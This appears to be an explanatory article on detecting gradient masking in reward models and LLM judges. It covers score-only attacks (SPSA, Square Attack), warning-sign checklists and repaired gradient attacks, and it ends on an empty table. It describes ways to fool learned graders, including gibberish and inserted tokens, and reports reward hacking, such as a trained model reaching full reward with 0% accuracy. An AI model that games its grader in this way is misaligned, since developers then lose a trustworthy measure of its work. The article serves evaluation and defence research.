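# Detecting gradient masking in reward models and LLM judges with score-only attacks

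## Learned graders and what gradient masking means

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model's gradients are useless for finding inputs that fool it, although such inputs exist. A gradient is the set of derivatives of a model's output with respect to its input. It shows which small changes to the input would raise the output fastest, and many of the standard attacks on neural networks follow it. When such an attack fails, the model may be robust, or its gradients may be masked. Researchers first described gradient masking in image classifiers, but it also matters for learned graders, the models that developers use to score the output of language models. A developer who mistakes masked gradients for robustness will train or select models with a grader that other attacks can fool.

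### Kinds of grader and their uses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually train it on preferences: for each prompt, people or an automated metric compare two responses and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard formulation, the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into the probability that A is the better one:

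P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is the S-shaped sigmoid function of r(A) − r(B). Training minimises log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which pushes the chosen score above the rejected one. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of them. A reward of 12 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

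*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes graders by how they produce the score. Many reward models are language models with an added linear layer that outputs a number. Others keep the ordinary language-model output and use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the score. The survey also distinguishes reward models that score only the final answer from process reward models, which score each reasoning step.

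A process reward model needs a rule for combining its step scores, and the rule affects what an attack can achieve. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two open families of such models for mathematics. They used the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates at each step the probability of eventual success. They used the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which locates the first error. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 would get 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

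An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines it as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps worked examples. The judge gives a single sample an absolute grade, compares two, and can rank three or more. It replies in text, such as "7" or "Yes". Software then extracts the grade and may average several runs to reduce randomness.

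Developers use all of these graders in reinforcement learning, where a language model generates responses, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes a pipeline with several graders. One compares each response with a fixed reference and returns its confidence that the response would win. Another, an LLM judge for research reports, gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Using an LLM judge in training can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge checked responses to 402 prompts against an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, the normalised result served as the reward, and fifty training steps cost about $12 in judge fees.

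Graders also select among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the grader picks the one to keep. The same scoring can filter training data. On benchmarks, LLM judges stand in for human raters. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used an LLM judge to compare language models after training, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any position bias.

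### What counts as fooling a grader

Adversarial examples are fairly simple to define for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines one as an altered image that is within a small distance of the original and that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a slight change to its pixels, so the original label is still correct.

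Text offers no such guarantee, because changing one word can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Raising the score therefore doesn't by itself expose a flaw in the grader, since the changed response may deserve the higher score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with a small LLM judge as the only source of reward. Without regularisation, the judge's score climbed sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the model began to produce surplus brackets and HTML tags. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from a grader without doing the task better, and the judge's score alone would not have revealed it.

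A success condition therefore needs a standard outside the grader. Tests of reward models often take this standard from preference data. Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected answer and count the attack as a success if the edited text outscores the chosen answer to the same prompt. They first discarded every prompt on which any of the tested reward models already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one, then sampled 100 of the remaining prompts and attacked all three rejected answers to each. Their condition assumes that the edits do not fix the rejected answer. This assumption is safe for scrambled letters but less safe for word replacements, which could in principle turn a wrong number into the right one. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses this problem for reasoning traces by requiring a verified change in correctness before checking whether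 the attacked trace scores higher.

Other conditions use different thresholds for success. When Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen answer, any increase in the score counts as success, so the success rates are not comparable with those for rejected answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) compares the scores of nonsense text with the mean reward of reference answers written by GPT-5. For one reward model, that mean was 17.48. Nonsense responses of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) scored above 30 on average, but the same responses cut to 1,792 tokens scored below the reference mean.

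The attack success rate, the share of attacked items on which the attack meets its condition, also needs a baseline. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a judge that grades from 1 to 5 gave a 4 or 5 to 37.7% of rejected answers before the attack and to 80.9% with adversarial tokens inserted. The attack added 43.2 percentage points, and the other 37.7 are the judge's ordinary error.

### Levels of access

The possible attacks on a grader depend on what the attacker can learn about it during the search. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates white-box, transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks on image classifiers. For language models, *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, adds a "gray-box" level at which the attacker gets limited signals such as log probabilities. These distinctions give five levels of access to a grader.

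| Access | What the attacker obtains | Example with a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The whole model, including the derivative of the score with respect to the input | A reward model with downloadable weights |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible verdict | A judge that returns log probabilities for "Yes" and "No" |
| Scores only | The final score of each submitted text | A hosted reward model that returns 3.72, or a judge that replies "7" |
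| Verdict only | The decision, without any measure of how close it was | A judge that names the better of two answers |
| Transfer | Fooling inputs from a search on a different model | Texts that fool an open grader, submitted to a closed one |

A gradient attack needs access to the grader's parameters. A score-only attack uses only the scores returned for its inputs, so it can run against any grader that returns a number. Of the editing attacks that Tamber and colleagues ran on reward models, only the gradient-guided token swaps required the model's parameters. Their random character and word edits needed only scores, as did replacements proposed by a separate language model. Labels such as "black-box" blur these differences, so Athalye and colleagues prefer to list what the attacker knows: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness at test time, and the type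 of output a query returns.

A defender can disable particular attacks without removing any of the inputs that fool the model, so more access to the model doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes several ways to do this for image classifiers. Non-differentiable components stop gradient attacks. Randomness inside the model and flat plateaus around the training examples disrupt score-based attacks that estimate a gradient from changes in the score. Training on adversarial examples from several other models weakens transfer attacks. Attacks that need only the final decision are potentially harder to stop in these ways, although they get less information from each query. Brendel and colleagues concluded that it is often extremely difficult to tell whether a model is robust or the attacks on it are too weak.

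### The definition and the three kinds

The term "gradient masking" goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016). They applied it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients, for example by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar training example. They objected that the model is still sensitive to changes in some directions, and an attacker can find those directions by other means. To show this, they queried a target classifier for labels, trained a substitute on the answers, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. One of their targets used defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradients near training points. A gradient attack failed when computed directly on that target but succeeded when computed on the undistilled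 substitute.

A second experiment from the same work comes closer to the problem of telling masking from robustness. The researchers trained classifiers on adversarial examples of a fixed perturbation size, then attacked them both directly and with examples transferred from a substitute model. After training at size 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time and transferred ones 38.54%, so the classifier was still vulnerable but its gradient no longer pointed to the weakness. After training at size 0.3, attacks of the same size rarely succeeded, whether direct (0.91%) or transferred (1.31%). When the attack size grew to 0.4, direct attacks on this second classifier succeeded more often than transferred ones, 29.56% against 10.30%, as one would expect when the gradient is useful to an attacker.

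Masking need not be deliberate. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) uses the term for anything that breaks attacks by making the gradient too small, too noisy or wrong in direction to be useful, whether or not the defender knows about it. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that necessarily mask gradients by design, which they divide into three kinds. The grader examples that follow use invented numbers for illustration. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient in each example is taken with respect to the embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens.

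Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, typically because some operation in the model has no useful derivative. Goodfellow's example is a staircase function that rounds the input before passing it to a sensitive network. The function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, yet the network is as easy to fool as before. Rounding the output has a similar effect. Suppose a grader computes 6.1 for a bad answer and reports 6. If an edit raises the internal value to 6.4, the reported score stays at 6 and its derivative is zero. An attacker with access to the weights can differentiate the unrounded value instead, but a score-only attacker sees only the rounded score and can't tell that the edit helped.

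Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. For example, a judge might write out randomly sampled reasoning before it answers "Yes" or "No", and approve a certain bad answer in 30% of runs. A gradient computed through one run describes the effect of an edit given the reasoning in that run. The next run may yield a quite different gradient, so a single sample misleads the attack. Athalye and colleagues dealt with randomised image defences by averaging the gradient over many samples.

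Gradients can vanish (shrink towards zero) or explode (grow out of control) as they pass back through a computation. Athalye and colleagues found such gradients in defences that repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next. Goodfellow notes that a single saturated sigmoid can also make the gradient vanish, because the gradient can round to zero on a digital computer. For example, a grader might pass an internal value z through a sigmoid to get a score s between 0 and 1. The derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s). For a bad answer with z = −20, both the score and the derivative are about 0.000000002, which 16-bit half-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Raising z to −12 would be a large step towards a high score, but the score would still be only about 0.000006. An attacker with the weights can bypass the sigmoid and optimise z directly.

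### Two graders with the same test result

Suppose two graders, A and B, are each tested on the same 1,000 rejected answers of 200 tokens. An attacker may replace up to five tokens in each answer, and the feasible set is every text within that limit. On each grader, the same gradient attack raises the rejected answer's score above the chosen one's in 20 cases, an attack success rate of 2%. On grader A, texts that fool the grader exist for only 25 of the answers, so the attack succeeded on most of the answers where it could. On grader B they exist for 900, but the attack missed 880 because the gradient is flat or misleading around nearly all the starting points. Trying every text would distinguish the two graders, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the feasible set for a single answer contains about 10³³ texts.

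A similar uncertainty surrounds Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested. They used gradients to optimise up to 100 added tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. On Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the mean score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. On the Qwen model the attack failed, and the mean fell from 0.658 without the tokens to 0.437 with 100 of them. Yet when the researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning against the same Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model had converged on a single stock sentence that made no mathematical claim and so contained no error to penalise.

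This doesn't establish gradient masking, because the two searches could edit different things. The gradient attack had to insert its tokens between the question and a flawed solution it couldn't change, and under the lowest-step rule one bad step is enough to keep the score low. The language model in training could leave the solution out. Its success shows that the Qwen grader has serious faults, but not whether the gradient attack missed any fooling inputs among the smaller set it was allowed to try. A developer who has only the failed gradient attack knows even less, and needs another way to tell a grader like A from a grader like B.

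## The view that a winning score-only attack exposes masked gradients

A developer who has a grader's weights can also attack it using only its scores. If this score-only attack succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed inputs that fool the grader. Researchers who study image classifiers take this outcome as evidence of gradient masking. Between 2018 and 2020 they used it, together with related checks, to show that many published defences were far weaker than they had appeared in their first evaluations.

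### The subset argument

Anyone who holds the weights can compute the score of any input, so they can run every score-only attack as well as compute gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore describe the black-box setting as a strict subset of the white-box one. The best attack with the weights must be at least as strong as the best attack without them, provided both search the same feasible set and must meet the same success condition. If a score-only attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack wasn't the strongest one possible with the weights.

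Inferring gradient masking from a winning score-only attack assumes that a gradient attack should beat a score-only attack whenever the gradients are useful. This assumption is plausible for images, because a gradient contains much more information than a score. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative with respect to all of them, whereas an attacker who estimated these derivatives by raising and lowering each number in turn would need 536,406 queries.

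In their guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient-based ones almost always, and they regard the opposite result as strong evidence of masking. They also recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide the problem. Suppose a gradient attack and a score-only attack each fool a grader on 20 of 1,000 answers. Both succeed 2% of the time, but if the two sets of 20 don't overlap, the gradient attack missed every answer the score-only attack found.

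### Five warning signs

A score-only win is one case of a broader pattern, in which an attack with more means at its disposal does no better than one with fewer. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this kind:

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck in a local optimum.
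2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, which the subset argument rules out for a well-aimed white-box attack.
3. Attacks without any limit on the size of the change fall short of 100% success. With no limit, an attacker could simply turn the image into a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the permitted distance.
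5. A larger permitted distance doesn't raise the success rate, although every input within the smaller distance is also within the larger one.

Checking for the third and fifth signs takes only a gradient attack and some arithmetic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences and found a clear case in one, an ensemble of networks based on error-correcting codes. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, a change of that size can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable operations from the gradient's path and attacked again. At a distance of 0.031, accuracy fell to 5%, against the 57% the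 designers had reported.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly.

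Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, had shown the second sign in its designers' own results. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. The winning attack was a transfer attack rather than a score-only one, but the inference is the same. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of signs may not cover every case of masking.

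### Obscurity

The warning signs are qualitative. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined a quantity for what an attack misses. Let θ be the parameters of a model m, ℓ a loss that is high when the model is wrong, and N(x) the set of permitted alterations of an input x with correct label y. The true adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss:

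L(θ) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

An evaluation with a particular attack f measures something else, the average loss on the inputs that f returns:

L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

An attack returns one member of N(x), and the loss there can't exceed the maximum over N(x), so L̂ is never greater than L for any attack. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's adversarial risk, whereas an ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of its average loss.

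L is usually impossible to compute, so obscurity is usually unknown too, but a second attack can put a lower bound on obscurity. For the two graders from the end of the previous section, the loss is 1 for each rejected answer on which an attack fools the grader. Grader A has a true risk of 0.025, and the gradient attack measured 0.020, so its obscurity is 0.005. Grader B has a true risk of 0.900 and an obscurity of 0.880, but the developer knows neither number.

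Suppose that a score-only attack fools grader B on 510 answers, including 10 of the 20 on which the gradient attack succeeded. Together the two attacks have fooled it on 520, so the true risk is at least 0.52 and the obscurity to the gradient attack is at least 0.50. No attack could have fooled grader A on more than 25 answers, so a large score-only win rules out a grader like A. If the score-only attack fails, both kinds of grader remain possible, because its result is also only a lower bound.

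### Estimating a gradient from scores

*Random Logit Scaling* describes two common approaches to score-only attacks: the 2026 paper distinguishes attacks that estimate the gradient from changes in the score from those that try random changes and keep the ones that help. Uesato and colleagues used an attack of the first kind, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It tries to lower the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the classifier has the image wrong. The attack proceeds as follows:

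1. Draw a random direction v, with an entry of +1 or −1 for every number in the image.
2. Query the model twice, at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance. Subtract the second margin from the first and divide by 2δ. The result is the slope along v.
3. Multiply this slope by v to get a rough estimate of the whole gradient.
4. Repeat with many random directions and average the estimates.
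5. Move the image a short way against the averaged gradient. If it is now outside the permitted distance from the original, project it back to the nearest permitted image.
6. Start again from the new image, until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on steps.

The method works because the fourth step averages the estimates. Suppose the margin is 2a + b for an image of two numbers, a and b, so the true gradient is (2, 1). Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 3, and the estimate is (3, 3). Along (1, −1) the slope is 1, and the estimate is (1, −1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (2, 1). Each component of an estimate mixes the derivative for one number with those for the others, and the unwanted parts cancel in the average because their signs are random.

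Images have far more than two numbers, so the cancellation takes many queries. Uesato and colleagues tested SPSA on an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifier's normal accuracy was 75%. The attack reduced this to 29% with 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192, the number they used in their main experiments. With a smaller budget, even this undefended model would have looked partly robust.

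SPSA measures the change in score over a distance of 2δ, while a gradient describes an infinitely small region around the input, so SPSA can detect a slope that masking hides from the gradient. Suppose a grader computes a score of 0.3 + 0.5x for an input x and reports it rounded down to the nearest tenth. At x = 0.13, the internal score is 0.365 and the grader reports 0.3. A slightly larger or smaller x gives the same reported score, so the gradient is 0. With δ = 0.3, SPSA queries the grader at x = 0.43 and x = −0.17, where the internal scores are 0.515 and 0.215 and the reported scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The estimated slope is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.5, which is the true slope of the unrounded score.

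The distance has to suit the rounding. With δ = 0.01, both queries in this example return 0.3, and SPSA is as blind as the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same situation for an image classifier that rounds its final scores very finely: ordinary gradient attacks would fail, and estimates from finite differences would still succeed. (SPSA can't run directly on text, since x + δv would not usually correspond to any sequence of tokens.)

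### What stronger attacks did to the defences of 2018

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each test limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. The table gives each defence's accuracy, first under an attack from the original evaluation and then under the strongest attack or combination of attacks they tried.

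| Defence | Images | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Type of stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Gradients through the whole system |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | SPSA in addition to gradients |

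A score-only attack won in only the first two rows. PixelDefend adjusts each image towards what a generative model considers likely, and then classifies the result. The gradient vanishes as it passes back through the many steps of this adjustment. JPEG compression has no useful derivative at all. In both cases the earlier figure came from adversarial examples that researchers had computed on the undefended classifier and transferred. SPSA queried the complete system and didn't need to differentiate any part of it. The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images because the attack took so much computation, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer search would have found more adversarial examples.

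The high-level guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans each image before classification, illustrates a simpler mistake. Its designers relied on transferred examples to test it, and these barely reduced its accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues applied an ordinary gradient attack to the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The gradients had been usable all along, so this isn't a case of gradient masking, even though the gap of 75 points is the largest in the table.

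Adversarial training serves as a control, because it was the one defence that Uesato and colleagues had not suspected of obscurity in advance. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and returns to the permitted region after each step, left the model with 47% accuracy. The score-only attack, SPSA, was weaker. It left the model with 51% accuracy and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This loss matters because a score-only win would not be evidence of masking if such attacks won against every model. Uesato and colleagues called the result "far from conclusive" as evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst case.

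### Random search

SPSA still follows a slope, though it measures it over a finite distance. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no slope at all. It first covers the image with vertical stripes, shifting each colour value up or down by the maximum permitted amount. It then picks a random square and, for each colour channel, randomly sets all the square's pixels to either the upper or the lower limit of their permitted range. It queries the model and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

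The shape of the changes affects how many queries the attack needs. Many image classifiers use convolutional filters, which respond to small square patches, so a square change affects a filter more than scattered pixels do. Square Attack fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on every test image, with an average of 73 queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and chose the sign of each change independently, the average rose to 401.

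Square Attack also beat gradient attacks on models with masked gradients. In one test, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been adversarially trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Their attacks instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. With that limit set at 2.5, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.2% after one run and 36.0% after 100 runs from random starting points. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in a single run.

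Other score-only attacks did much worse on the same model at the same distance. SignHunter, for example, left the model with 94.9% accuracy because it searched only a small part of the permitted region. A developer who had compared PGD with SignHunter alone would have seen no sign of masking.

In a second case, a better gradient attack behaved as the subset argument predicts. Clean logit pairing trains a model by penalising differences between its outputs for pairs of images. On a digit classifier trained this way, one run of PGD left 62.4% accuracy, one run of Square Attack left 6.1%, and PGD with 10,000 random restarts left 4.1%. The gradients led to the adversarial examples only from a small share of starting points, and the score-only attack revealed this with a fraction of the computation.

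### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built Square Attack into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure for the defence if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, uses gradients to find the smallest change that alters the classification. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, is the only one that doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein included it for diversity. Some classifiers defeated one or more of the attacks almost entirely, but at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates also tended to succeed on different images.

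"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" reports AutoAttack results for 49 deterministic models from recent publications. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. On most of the CIFAR-10 models, the strongest gradient attack beat the score-only Square Attack, as it should when gradients are useful. A standard adversarially trained model, for example, kept 44.28% accuracy under the best gradient attack and 53.10% under Square Attack. On the nine handwritten-digit classifiers, however, Square Attack was the strongest single attack for eight and tied for strongest on the ninth.

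Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on one CIFAR-10 defence, k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, making the output jump. These jumps were meant to make the gradient useless. The best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 32.34% accuracy, Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. FAB found no adversarial examples.

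Researchers also treat a score-only attack's failure to beat gradient attacks as a sign of robustness. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) preferred Square Attack to SPSA for this test because Square Attack was stronger, and concluded from its limited success that the proposed defence didn't depend on masking. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) made the same inference for a malware detector, because gradient-free attacks had success rates of 18.7% to 31.5%, comparable to or lower than those of gradient attacks.

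The subset argument doesn't support this reading because it applies only when the score-only attack wins. A loss may mean only that the attack was weak or that the defence targets such attacks, as the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does.

### Repairing the gradient attack

A score-only win shows that the gradient attack missed something, but not why. Carlini and colleagues advise examining the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded and investigating what stopped the white-box attack. The next step is to correct the suspected fault and rerun the gradient attack. If the repaired attack matches or beats the score-only attack, this confirms the diagnosis. The repaired attack also gives a tighter bound on the true risk, usually with less computation, since Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude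 less efficient than gradients.

Sometimes the problem is the loss function that the attack tries to increase. Most gradient attacks use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. When the correct class's logit is far above the others, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, as it does for a saturated sigmoid. Rescaling the logits can restore the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions. For example, if the correct class's logit leads the only other class's by 120, dividing both by 100 reduces the lead to 1.2 and gives the other class a probability of about 0.23.

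Croce and Hein avoided the problem with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. One CIFAR-10 defence they tested kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The score-only Square Attack reduced this to 35.82%, but PGD with a version of the new loss that targets specific wrong classes reduced it to 0.00%. The problem still occurs in newer work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data, traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, and overcame them with a modified form of the same loss.

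Changing the loss was not enough to break k-winners-take-all, because the difficulty was in the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around a few images and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so each gradient was valid only within a tiny stretch. They therefore estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image and followed it for 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence from the published 50.0% to 0.16%, far lower than AutoAttack had reduced it.

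Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a more general fix for operations without a useful derivative. The attack runs the model unchanged to compute its output, but replaces the operation with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. For the grader that rounds its score down to tenths, BPDA would keep the rounding on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass. At x = 0.13 the grader would still report 0.3, but the attack would use a derivative of 0.5, the value SPSA estimated from two queries. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack may need more steps than usual.

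Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding with BPDA, replacing the hard thresholds with ramps on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, the defence had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, but BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same permitted distance. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained it against their weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the stronger one.

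An attacker can correct for a defence's randomness by averaging the gradient over random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attack optimises the model's expected output. A defence that randomly resizes and pads its inputs had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried. They had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

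PixelDefend allows a direct comparison between a score-only attack and a repaired gradient attack. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the vanishing gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues had reduced it to about 10% with SPSA, a score-only attack, using a different implementation and the same limit on pixel changes.

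## The view that the comparison can mislead in both directions

In most of the cases described so far, a score-only attack beat a gradient attack, which led researchers to a real fault that a better gradient attack confirmed. But other experiments show that a model can have masked gradients without any of the five warning signs, and that a score-only attack can do slightly better than a gradient attack on a model whose gradients seem sound.

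### Noise that hinders both attacks

Designers of defences often use the warning signs as a checklist. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports several of them as sanity checks. Its classifier kept 81.6% to 91.5% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from other models, which was higher than its accuracy under attacks that used its weights. The paper presents this as evidence against masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues cite eight papers that use the signs this way and offer a counterexample.

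The counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs every time the network runs. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, and allowed an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Under PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 65.44% to 70.26%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 62.70%, so the noisy network was less robust than the plain one. With changes of up to 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it, but averaging lowered the noisy network's accuracy to 44.50%.

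The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, including six transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Averaging gradients alone didn't always expose the problem. Under a one-step attack with averaged gradients, all six noisy transformers still looked slightly more robust than the originals.

In this counterexample, Popovic and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced parametric noise injection for the claim that the method shows none of the five signs. Their own experiments use only gradient attacks, so they don't show how a score-only attack would have done on the same networks.

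However, a noisy model could pass, because noise also disrupts score-only attacks. A gradient attack can therefore be badly weakened and still outperform them. Suppose a judge's score for the same text varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an edit would raise the average score by 0.1. An attacker who scores the text once before and once after the edit will see an increase only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging 100 scores before and 100 after raises this to 92%, but takes 200 queries to test one edit.

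Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist. They warn that even the longer list may not cover every case.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Averaging works against noise because random errors cancel, but it doesn't help when a model's scores are consistently misleading. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* produces such scores by altering the probabilities a classifier returns, without changing the classifier itself.

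Let f be the margin that the attacker tries to reduce, measured here as the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. The attacker sees only the altered version f̃, so the defence looks for altered probabilities that minimise

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩

which is the inner product of the true gradient and the gradient implied by the returned probabilities. It is negative when following the returned scores would take the attacker away from the adversarial examples. The defence can't solve this problem exactly, because the answer depends on the altered probabilities themselves. It therefore approximates the implied gradient using the derivatives of the classifier's own logits. Two constraints limit the distortion: the top class must stay the same, and the total change in the probabilities has a budget of 0.5.

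For example, a small change to an image might reduce the true margin between the top two classes from 0.50 to 0.45. If the margin computed from the returned probabilities rises from 0.40 to 0.52, a random search will discard the change.

For very small random steps, the chance that the returned score incorrectly indicates whether a step helped is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the gradients of the true and returned scores. The researchers measured this angle during Square Attack on ten ImageNet images. Per-image averages ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. Many were near 50°, which corresponds to an error on about 28% of steps.

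The effect on attacks was large. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
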